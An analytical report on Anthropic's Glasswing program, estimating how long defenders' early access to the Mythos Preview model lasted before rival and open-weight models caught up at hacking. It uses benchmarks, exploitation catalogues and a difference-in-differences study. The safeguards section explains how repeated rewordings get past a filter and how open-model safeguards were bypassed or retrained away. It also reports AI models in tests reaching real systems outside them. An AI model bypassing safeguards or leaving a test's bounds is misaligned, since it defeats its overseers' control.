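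A rival can also copy part of a model's ability through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. This requires many questions, so it may show up in the developer's records as accounts sending questions systematically on every topic. TheNote's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, a summary of an Axios article, mentions researchers who suspect that the Chinese company Z.ai distilled its model GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both of which were on public sale. If they are right, withholding Mythos Preview protected the head start only partly, because rivals could still learn from the next-best models.

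### Leaked findings

Attackers don't need the model if they can get the list of unfixed flaws it has found. The closest precedent for sharing such details with defenders early is the Microsoft Active Protections Program, through which Microsoft has given security companies details of flaws shortly before releasing the fixes, so that the companies can update their antivirus and firewall products in time.

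On 13 March 2012, Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Within days, code that attacked the flaw appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognised data in the code that he had written for his confidential report. In May, Microsoft expelled one of the program's members, the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

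In July 2025, attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, a day before Microsoft released its first fixes. Members of the program had received details of the flaws over the previous two weeks, and Microsoft investigated whether one of them had leaked them. The timing suggested a leak but did not prove one, because a researcher had used the flaws at a public hacking contest in May and other people may have worked out where to look. Microsoft later stopped giving demonstration code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China.

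The 2012 leak was traceable because the thief reused Auriemma's data. If an attacker instead reads a stolen report and writes a new exploit, the attack looks like rediscovery. AI makes leaks and rediscoveries harder to tell apart, because it is more plausible that someone with a similar model found the flaw independently. Members of Microsoft's program had to keep each secret for at most two weeks, whereas some of Anthropic's reports to open-source maintainers have stayed open for more than 90 days.

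### How far behind are rival companies?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Glasswing announcement. Epoch AI found that the early test results suggesting it was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview were mostly misleading. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Glasswing partners received. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks, which left little room for the better one to score higher.

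Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. At the trend's pace, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have arrived in early November, and one as good as GPT-5.5 in late June or July. The two models are about four months of normal progress apart, although the intervals overlap.

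The comparison covers exploit writing much better than finding flaws, for which Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark. Older models were already good at finding flaws, so the partners may have started with only a small lead in that skill.

OpenAI had caught up in exploit writing by the summer. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June, day 77, that an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber beat even Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. But OpenAI offered that model only to vetted defenders, so attackers had not caught up.

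### How far behind are open models?

Attackers benefit most directly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far these models trail closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pairs each open model with a closed model that performed about as well and counts the months between their releases.

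On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of 4 months. On simulated company networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of nearly 7 months. AISI gives the network tests less weight because it has few of them, but they are more like a real attack. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking.

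If open models are 4 to 7 months behind, one as good as Mythos Preview would arrive between 7 August and 7 November, counting from the announcement on 7 April. This assumes that Mythos Preview was in line with the trend. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jump. If Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend and open models stay 4 to 7 months behind the trend, they would match it 11 to 14 months after its announcement, between March and June 2027.

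Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, giving attackers a much better model sooner than that calculation implies. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic on 29 September that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Seventeen days later, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Counted back from its August release, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview came out.

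The two assessments use different thresholds. Fasano and colleagues stress that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete exploits without help. Lee and Barry use Epoch AI's index, which averages many tests. Z.ai's own results, in *GLM-5.3* (2026), show how much depends on the choice of test:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (trigger a known flaw) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
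| ExploitBench (progress towards a full exploit) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploits built within two hours) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |

Open models had caught up on CyberGym by August, but Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark is nearly saturated, in which case equal scores are weak evidence of equal capability. GLM-5.3 trailed Fable 5 on two other benchmarks, scoring 70% as much on ExploitBench and building 58% as many exploits on ExploitGym. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in a test by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading closed ones.

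GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes the whole improvement to post-training, in which developers teach a finished base model particular skills. The ExploitBench score more than doubled in about two months, so a lag measured in June was out of date by August. Z.ai writes that hacking ability grew faster than it had expected, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained the model to find flaws. A developer that plans a head start around its rivals' published models can't assume that those rivals will need a new base model to catch up.

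General benchmarks give shorter lags, but they are a poor guide to hacking ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model 93 days behind the best closed ones on 3 December. A 93-day lag from 7 April would have ended on 9 July, but the best open model for hacking on that date was still GLM-5.2.

### Counting the days

The end date depends on the threshold, even within a single test. Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated network in three of ten attempts in April. In July, a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it in one of ten. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The head start over open models lasted 111 days if the threshold is completing the network at all. If the threshold is matching Mythos Preview's reliability, ten attempts are too few to tell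 whether Kimi K3 met it, because a model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in about 15% of such tests.

Other tests separate the models more clearly. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable US models. In ExploitBench, the US models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

The table compares possible end points. Its last column uses Commey's illustrative assumption that a selected defender takes 146 days on average to put protection in place, so the share protected after t years is 1 − e^(−2.5t).

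| Event that ends the head start | Date | Days after 7 April | Selected defenders protected by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reported unauthorised use | 7 April | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 16 | 10% |
| Fable 5, with safeguards | 9 June | 63 | 35% |
| Kimi K3's weights | 27 July (planned) | 111 | 53% |
| Comparable open weights, 4-month lag | 7 August | 122 | 57% |
| GLM-5.3's weights | about 28 August | 143 | 62% |
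| Comparable open weights, 7-month lag | 7 November | 214 | 77% |
| Open models follow the old trend | March to June 2027 | 334–426 | 90–95% |

For ordinary criminals, the release of GLM-5.3's weights is probably the most useful end point for the defenders' head start, since it gave everyone a model that can build complete exploits. By that measure, the head start lasted a little under five months. Attackers who needed Mythos Preview's full skill still lacked it then, unless they had obtained it some other way. Attackers who only wanted to find simple flaws may never have been behind.

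### What safeguards add

The 63 days before Fable 5 launched are a fair measure of the defenders' head start only if its safeguards were useless. If the safeguards had worked perfectly, the launch would have given attackers nothing and the head start would have continued. Their actual effectiveness was somewhere in between, and the share of harmful requests they block is not enough to determine it.

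Suppose they block 90% of attempts. An attacker who tries 20 independent wordings has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting through at least once. If the company closes the account after three attempts, the chance falls to 27%. Protection therefore depends heavily on whether the company notices repeated attempts and how easily an attacker can open another account. It also depends on what a bypass lets the attacker do. The bypass that Amazon's researchers found gave them far less than unrestricted use of the model.

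A company that runs its model on its own servers can also repair a bypass or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and none of these techniques worked on Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but the exact rate matters little for an open model, because its users can retrain it to stop refusing. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its own tests of open models, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting exploits.

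Z.ai ran its own short staged deployment of GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access and holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Two weeks is enough for a company to patch its own servers, but organisations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to fully fix even flaws that attackers were already using.

### Partners that joined later

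All these figures count from 7 April, but most Glasswing partners joined later. The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June had 7 days before Fable 5 and 87 days before GLM-5.3's weights. The 50 organisations that started in April had 63 and 143 days. The average head start across all 200 was therefore 21 days to Fable 5 and 101 days to GLM-5.3. This average counts a small utility and Microsoft equally, although an early start for Microsoft protects far more people. It also ignores the weeks of access that many of the first partners had before the announcement.

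Defenders outside the program had no head start, and some of them benefited from the open models that ended the head start for those inside it. Axios reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards kept leading US models from helping. Z.ai now also offers open-source maintainers free scans with a GLM model. These scans may have given maintainers not selected by Anthropic or OpenAI their first access to a model of this kind, at about the same time as attackers got it.

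## What can records of real attacks show?

By autumn 2026, anyone could download a model able to build complete exploits. If the defenders' head start had left attackers with fewer flaws to use, the effect should begin to appear in records of exploitation in the wild, meaning real attacks, not tests. The two main public catalogues come from the US agency CISA and from VulnCheck. Both list flaws that somebody has attacked at least once, regardless of the number of victims, and neither counts attacks.

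### How an attack gets into the records

*Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry in CISA's catalog: the flaw has a CVE identifier, there is a clear remedy such as a fix, and CISA has reliable evidence that somebody ran malicious code on a machine without its owner's permission. Failed attempts also count, as do attacks on decoy machines. Scanning for vulnerable machines and publishing a demonstration exploit don't count. An entry therefore shows that somebody tried to use the flaw, but not that anyone suffered a loss.

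CISA receives evidence from researchers, software makers and other partners, and adds a flaw to its list within 24 hours. According to SC Magazine, it also pays for commercial data on attacks. Outsiders can't always check the evidence. SecurityWeek noted that some listed flaws had no apparent public reports of attacks, although CISA confirmed that attackers had used them all.

VulnCheck's catalogue is larger and records when the first public report of an attack appeared. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws for which the first evidence of attack appeared in the first half of the year. Each of 79 sources was the first to report an attack on at least one of them. Patchstack, which specialises in website plugins, was first for 70 flaws and CISA for 19. VulnCheck's own decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 of the flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

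*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) dates the first attack on a flaw by the earliest of three events: CISA listing the flaw, VulnCheck listing it, or the first report in VulnCheck's records appearing. If that date is no later than the CVE entry's publication, the paper classifies the attack as zero-day exploitation. These dates show when an attack became public knowledge, which can be later than when it began. Suppose attackers secretly use a flaw in March, the software's maker publishes the flaw in April, and an investigator reports the March attack in June. The data will show an N-day attack (one after publication) in June instead of a zero-day attack in March.

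Evidence often arrives late. These are the 495 flaws from the first half of 2026:

| First evidence of attack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| By the day the CVE entry appeared | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year later | 148 | 30% |

A flaw published after Glasswing's launch had been public for at most seven months by early November, so the catalogues are probably still missing many of the attacks they will eventually record. The table may understate the delay, because makers and researchers published fewer flaws in earlier years, leaving fewer old flaws to turn up late.

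### What the catalogues miss

An attack that nobody notices never produces an entry, and the most skilled attackers are the hardest to notice. Even among attacks that people do detect, coverage depends on whose product is involved. CISA's *BOD 22-01* created the agency's catalogue for flaws that carry significant risk to the US federal government, which uses little Chinese equipment. Mosk followed flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 up to late October 2026:

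| | Glasswing firms | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with evidence of attack within 90 days | 1.83% | 0.61% |
| Flaws with evidence of attack by October 2026 | 2.39% | 1.61% |
| Median time from publication to first evidence | 0 days | 175 days |
| Share of the attacked flaws that CISA listed | 72% | 6% |

After 90 days, attackers appear to have used flaws in the Glasswing firms' products three times as often as those in the comparison group's. With longer follow-up, the ratio falls to about 1.5. A comparison over a short period partly measures how quickly people notice attacks on each group's products.

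Changes in record-keeping can also look like changes in attacks. The number of exploited flaws in VulnCheck's catalogue grew markedly for flaws published from 2024 onwards. VulnCheck links this to three companies that began assigning many more CVE identifiers to flaws in plugins for WordPress, popular software for running websites. Attackers may already have been using such flaws before that change.

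Some organisations both run the defence and report the attacks. Mosk notes that the Glasswing firms' own security teams do part of the detection. This could distort the figures even if everyone reports honestly. A company may report fewer attacks if it moves staff from looking for intruders to repairing flaws, or more if its new model helps it spot intruders. VulnCheck also has a conflict of interest, because it decides what goes into the catalogue it uses to criticise Glasswing.

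### Predicted attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, without waiting for confirmed reports. FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to security incidents, publishes a score every day for every flaw with a CVE entry. The score is based on attack activity that security companies observe and on features of the flaw, such as its type and whether exploit code is public.

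If 200 flaws each have a score of 1%, and the scores are accurate, attackers will use about two of them in the next month. The scores help a company decide what to patch first, but they don't show which flaws attackers will use or whether attackers have already used any. Mosk cautions that early scores depend largely on a flaw's features, so they partly measure how dangerous the flaw looks.

A score can also fall while attacks continue. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-26980* shows one flaw's EPSS score dropping from 63% in late May to 16% on 15 June, although attackers had been using the flaw since early May. EPSS changed its model in June, which may explain the drop. An evaluator who treated the score as a measure of risk would have recorded a large improvement even if nobody was safer.

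### Two exploited flaws out of 442

Critics of Glasswing have based an argument on that flaw and one other. By early November, VulnCheck had found 442 CVE entries crediting Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026. It had evidence of attacks on only two of the 442, or 0.45%.

The first flaw was in Ghost, a program for publishing websites. It let a stranger read a site's database, including the key that gives control of the site. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR · TryGhost/Ghost* (2026) dates the fix to 18 February, seven weeks before Glasswing's launch. Intertec Systems' *CVE-2026-26980 Ghost Exploited to Hijack 700+ Sites for ClickFix Attacks* dates the first observed attacks to 7 May, 78 days after the fix and the same day an exploit appeared in a public database. Attackers used stolen keys to add malicious code to articles and try to trick visitors into infecting their own computers.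 ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (2026) reports more than 700 affected domains, some belonging to universities and cybersecurity firms.

The second flaw was in HFS, a file-sharing server made by Rejetto. Attackers could forge an administrator's session and then run their own commands. The Hacker News' *Attackers Target Rejetto HFS Flaw That Enables Admin Session Forgery and RCE* (2026) reports that attackers tried to exploit the flaw after demonstration code was published. VulnCheck observed the exploitation, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rejetto HFS CVE-2026-61500 Under Active Exploitation* (2026).

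The usual comparison for the 0.45% is VulnCheck's figure of 1.4% for all flaws, but the two percentages measure different things. The 1.4% divides the flaws with their first evidence of attack in the first half of 2026, many of them years old, by the CVE entries published in those six months. The 0.45% covers only entries that credit Anthropic, most of them recent. Fairer comparisons give smaller differences:

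| Comparison | Rate | Exploited flaws expected among 442 |
|---|---|---|
| All newly exploited flaws ÷ new CVE entries, first half of 2026 | 1.4% | 6.2 |
| Flaws outside the Glasswing, Chinese and 26 other large firms, attacked within 90 days (Mosk) | 0.98% | 4.3 |
| New CVE entries attacked within 31 days, first half of 2026 | about 0.6% | 2.5 |
| CVE entries that credit Anthropic | 0.45% | 2 (observed) |

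The last comparison rate is VulnCheck's count of roughly 200 flaws attacked within a month, divided by the total of about 35,000 new entries implied by VulnCheck's 1.4% figure. With only two cases, chance alone could easily explain the gap between two and four. A 95% confidence interval for Anthropic's rate, about 0.05% to 1.6%, includes every rate in the table.

The 442 entries, like the dashboard's fixes, probably leave out most flaws that partners found in their own products. Many of the entries may also be unrelated to Glasswing. In an April tally, VulnCheck found 40 CVE entries that credited Anthropic's researchers, and only one of them named the project. The 442 also can't include flaws that nobody has published yet. If an attacker uses one of these, the eventual CVE entry may credit whoever caught the attack. The count could therefore miss cases in which Glasswing found a flaw but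 attackers used it before users had a fix.

VulnCheck takes the low share as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. A supporter of Glasswing can reply that a low share is exactly what one would expect if makers had fixed the flaws in time. The share alone can't settle this, but other data could:

| Evidence | If the flaws were unimportant | If makers fixed them in time |
|---|---|---|
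| Independent testers try to exploit the old versions | Few exploits work on normally configured machines | Many work |
| Surveys of who ran the software before the fix | Few machines, or only well-isolated ones | Many machines that attackers could reach |
| Decoys running patched versions | Hardly anyone tries the flaws | Attackers try and fail |
| Attackers' tools that leak or that police seize | No exploits for these flaws | Exploits that stopped working after the fix |

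Attempts on patched machines would be especially informative, because they would show that the fix had blocked attackers who wanted to use the flaw. CISA's rules count such attempts as exploitation, so a flaw could be listed as exploited even if its fix worked everywhere. A catalogue would need to separate failed attempts from successful ones before anyone could use it to judge fixes.

The Ghost flaw doesn't fit either explanation. It was important enough that attackers used it to hijack hundreds of sites, and Ghost's maker had released a fix 11 weeks before the first known attack. But the owners of those sites hadn't installed the fix. The fix also came out before Glasswing's launch, so the case is poor evidence about the project.

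### The rise in autumn 2026

For most of the year, officials saw many more fixes but no matching rise in attacks. In early November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was still warning mainly about the future, and its chief executive predicted an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws.

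On 24 November the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using software built for authorised testing, which directs an AI model through the steps of a break-in. They combined it with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. The NCSC said that the attackers weren't exploiting any new kinds of weakness, that their activity was easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of it. It gave a forgotten key and an unprotected connection to a company's systems as examples of what AI can now find in minutes.

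The two November statements can both be true if attackers were mostly getting in through stolen keys and old mistakes, which a catalogue of newly exploited flaws does not record. The NCSC may also have needed two months to recognise the trend. The announcement gave no totals. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, which could serve as a baseline for later comparison.

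Other countries reported similar changes. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate in October was about eight times that in spring, although a reported breach doesn't necessarily involve a software flaw. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek.

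In November CISA listed a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images, that AI agents had exploited as a zero-day to take full control of a machine, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026). One case doesn't contradict the NCSC's general picture, but it shows that AI agents have exploited a previously unknown flaw outside the laboratory.

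By mid-November, the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported that the exploited share had stayed near VulnCheck's figure of 1.4%. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a constant share of a growing total means more exploited flaws. If 1.4% applied to the whole year so far, about 1,400 flaws would have been exploited. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 884 for all of 2025. About 900 of the 1,400 would have appeared since July, at more than twice the monthly rate of the first half of the year. Either exploitation has risen sharply or the 1.4% is out of date.

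### Why the trend can't settle the question

Attacks could rise even if Glasswing worked. Suppose they rise from 1,000 a month to 1,300. The program prevented 300 a month if attacks would otherwise have reached 1,600, but added 100 if they would otherwise have reached 1,200. The recorded rise is the same in both cases. The autumn attacks also began soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, and supporters of giving defenders a head start expect attacks to rise once attackers get better models. Repairing previously unknown software flaws also does little to stop someone who has found a forgotten access key.

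A fall in recorded attacks wouldn't show that the program had worked, either, because police might have arrested a prolific gang or attackers might have become harder to detect. A fall in the percentage of published flaws that are exploited is even weaker evidence, because publishing thousands of flaws that nobody wants to attack lowers the percentage without preventing any attacks. In VulnCheck's data, the ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVE entries peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and had been declining for more than two years before Glasswing.

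The timing figures for the first half of 2026 could reflect progress by defenders or faster attacks. The share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%, but the median time from publication to the first evidence of attack also fell, from 120 days to 80. Half of that six-month period had passed before Glasswing began. Comparing firms that had early access with firms that didn't can remove some of the other influences on these figures, because both groups faced the same conditions that autumn.

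### Attacks and harm

Even a perfect record of attacks on software flaws would not measure harm, because many attackers don't need a flaw. During security tests over the summer, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. In most cases they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Fraud often doesn't need a flaw either, as with the fraudulent $1.5 million transfer that a Glasswing bank stopped.

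Losses also vary widely between attacks. Slaughter and May (2025), a law firm, cites an estimate of more than £300 million for a single ransomware attack on the retailer Marks and Spencer. In a year with one attack of that size and 100 attacks costing £10,000 each, a program that prevented 90 of the small ones would cut the number of attacks by 89% but the losses by only 0.3%. Preventing only the large attack would remove nearly all the losses but barely change the count.

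British figures show that the severity of incidents can rise while their number stays the same. Out-Law News' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks* reports that nationally significant attacks doubled in a year while the NCSC received the same number of calls for support.

The victim's preparations affect the losses too. A company with tested backups may be running again in a day, while another loses weeks of sales to the same attack. AI models that help defenders restore systems faster would reduce harm even if attackers broke in just as often. To detect that benefit, evaluators would need to know how long intruders stayed, what they took and what recovery cost. CISA's and VulnCheck's catalogues record none of these.

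## Did firms with early access do better than firms without it?

Epoch AI counts the high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 large software makers and open-source projects. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the monthly record was about 490. The count reached about 1,550 in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July, five times the old record. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) also reports a rise across all organisations that issue CVE identifiers, from 2,926 serious flaws in March to 5,421 in July and 8,492 in October.

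Glasswing can't account for all of this. Epoch AI's 21 organisations include partners such as Microsoft and Google, but also firms that Anthropic has never named as partners. One of these, Oracle, fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier (Carrier Management, 2026). *Oracle Patches Over 1,200 Vulnerabilities With October 2026 CPU* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that its October update covered another 1,209. Oracle may have been among the unnamed organisations that got access in June, or it may have used other models.

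Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* objects to choosing a set of organisations and adding up their flaws. It examined the 100 largest issuers of CVE identifiers one by one and found that only 24 had recently begun issuing them faster. But it was written during the US government's June suspension, before the biggest increases. Counting issuers also gives a small database of website plugins the same weight as Microsoft.

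### The spending objection

Firms with early access received both the model and money to search with it. Epoch AI pointed out in June that Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In a hypothetical example, an old model finds 10 flaws for every $10,000 spent and a new one finds 15. A firm that switches to the new model and raises its budget from $10,000 to $50,000 goes from finding 10 flaws to finding 75. Of that 7.5-fold increase, the better model accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the larger budget for a factor of 5.

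Epoch AI still saw a practical advantage in Mythos Preview because the model raised fewer false alarms and rated the severity of flaws more accurately, which saves time for the people who check its findings. Epoch AI found much weaker evidence that the model finds more flaws for the same money.

Firms with early access got the model and the credits at the same time, so comparing them with firms without access measures only the combined effect of the two. That is enough to judge the program, but not to tell whether giving firms the same budget for public models would have worked as well.

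### Comparing changes instead of levels

Difference-in-differences is a method for separating a program's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. It compares the change in a group that got the program with the change over the same period in a group that didn't. Suppose firms with early access go from publishing 30 flaws a month to 90, while firms without it go from 10 to 20. Access may not explain the whole increase in the first group, because the second group's number doubled without it. If the first group's number would have doubled anyway, it would have reached 60, so access raised it by half, to 90.

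The method compares each group with its own past, so the groups can differ in size. It works only if the groups would have grown at the same rate without the program. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can check whether the groups were growing at the same rate before the program began.

Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, published the only such study of Glasswing so far in November 2026. His 13 firms with access are the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. He compares them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, because Anthropic's terms bar Chinese companies from all its models and none of them could join later. He counts the flaws published in each firm's products every month from October 2025 to September 2026, which gives 280 firms × 12 months = 3,360 observations, and estimates this equation:

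log(1 + Nᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β × Glasswingᵢ × Postₜ + εᵢₜ

Nᵢₜ is the number of flaws published for firm i in month t. αᵢ captures the firm's usual level, δₜ captures anything that affected all firms that month, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. Glasswingᵢ × Postₜ is 1 for a firm with access from the month it got access, and 0 otherwise. β measures how much faster disclosures grew at firms with access than at firms without it. The logarithm turns growth into percentages, and adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero in months with no published flaws.

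Mosk's estimate of β is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, firms with access published roughly 120% more flaws than they would have if their flaw counts had grown at the same rate as the Chinese firms' counts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 230%. The starting average was 29 flaws a month, so the estimate implies about 36 more per firm.

An event study repeats the calculation for each month separately, to show when the groups diverged. Mosk uses February 2026 as the starting point, because launch partners were already using the model in March:

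| Period | Firms with access relative to Chinese firms, compared with February |
|---|---|
| Three to six months before access | 38% lower to 3% higher |
| The month before access (March for launch partners) | 43% higher |
| First month of access | 27% higher |
| Second month of access | 68% higher |
| Later months | 62% to 189% higher |

The earliest differences are not statistically significant, individually or jointly. Mosk also ran a placebo test, in which he pretended that the launch had happened in April 2025. A method prone to false effects should have produced one in this test, but the estimate was a 3% fall, well within the range of chance.

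These checks are reassuring but not conclusive. When Mosk extended the data back to January 2024 and allowed the Glasswing firms a separate growth trend, he found that they were growing about 1.9% a month faster than the Chinese firms. Allowing for this trend lowers the estimated effect from 120% to about 100%, though part of the trend may reflect the surge after the launch, which is in the same data.

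### Why the estimates range from 40% to 210%

Mosk's second comparison group is 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and several security companies. Against them, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40%, and the confidence interval runs from a 5% fall to a doubling. (A different test, which treats each Glasswing firm as a single observation, gives a 3% probability of so large a difference by chance.)

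This figure is smaller partly because it covers a shorter period. Mosk had to end this comparison in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June. The gap with the Chinese firms was also much smaller in April and May than it was later.

The 26 firms may also be a flawed comparison group. At the launch, Anthropic gave access to over 40 organisations that it didn't name, and some of these could be among the 26. One certainly is Cloudflare, which the study treats as a firm without access even though it had used Mythos Preview and reported its results by late May. Cloudflare publishes about one flaw a month, so it can't have changed the result much. But if larger firms on the list also had access, the 40% figure is too low.

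A larger estimate comes from weighting the firms differently. The main equation gives each firm equal weight, so a doubling at CrowdStrike, which published about one flaw a year, counts about as much in principle as one at Microsoft. Total flaws grew faster:

| | Before access | After access | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing firms, flaws per firm per month | 29.2 | 115.5 | 4.0 times |
| Chinese firms, all flaws per month | 157 | 193 | 1.2 times |

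Dividing 4.0 by 1.2 gives roughly 3.2. Mosk's version of this calculation, a Poisson regression, gives 3.1, or an increase of about 210%. The main equation could overstate the effect of access because most of the Chinese firms publish no flaws in a typical month, and log(1 + N) barely changes when a firm goes from almost none to slightly more. If every firm in both groups had doubled its disclosures, the main equation would have shown a large effect where there was none. The Poisson regression doesn't have this fault, and its estimate is higher than the main equation's.

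The average hides large differences between firms:

| Flaws published per month | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Apple | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Cisco | 28 | 30 | 75 |
| Linux Foundation | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle (not a named partner) | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Adobe (not a named partner) | 64 | 53 | 144 |
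| Tenda (Chinese) | 42 | 49 | 30 |

Google and Microsoft account for over 80% of the partners' total increase in April and May. Apple and Cisco also had the model, but their numbers barely changed until June. They may have needed longer to write fixes, which usually come out with the notice.

### Were the extra flaws new and serious?

Mosk finds little sign that the increase came from firms publishing trivial flaws or old ones they had held back. High-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times the expected number. Flaws that a stranger can exploit over the internet without a password roughly doubled.

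To check for old flaws, he used the date each CVE identifier was reserved, which is usually after the maker has confirmed the flaw. At Glasswing firms, the median wait between reservation and publication fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months didn't change. The short wait rules out a mass release of old outside reports, but it doesn't prove that the flaws were discovered recently, because a firm that finds a flaw itself may not reserve an identifier until the fix is ready.

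The firms' own teams increased their credited finds from about 4 a month per firm to 32. This is the study's best evidence that access to the model mattered, since these teams were the ones who had it. But their finds account for only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders tripled, from 18 a month per firm to 54, and it is not known who found the rest.

Most of those outsiders didn't have Mythos Preview. Some were probably security companies or other Glasswing partners checking each other's software, but reports by people with no stated employer tripled as well. Something other than early access, perhaps public AI models or excitement about AI bug-hunting, was increasing the number of flaws found in these firms' products. It increased the number in Chinese products much less, so the comparison with Chinese firms overstates Glasswing's effect.

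### Was Mythos Preview responsible?

Chinese firms could not use Mythos Preview or the public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and relied on domestic models that were weaker at hacking. Comparing them with American firms therefore partly measures the effect of access to American AI in general.

Mosk tested part of this by adding a separate effect for all Glasswing firms from February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public. The estimated effect of Mythos Preview then fell from 120% to 63%, and the effect starting with the Opus release was 57%. He writes that the effect of Mythos Preview remains, but it is only about half as large. The split is rough because partners began using Mythos Preview in March, which the calculation counts under Opus. The Poisson version still attributes nearly all of the effect to Mythos Preview.

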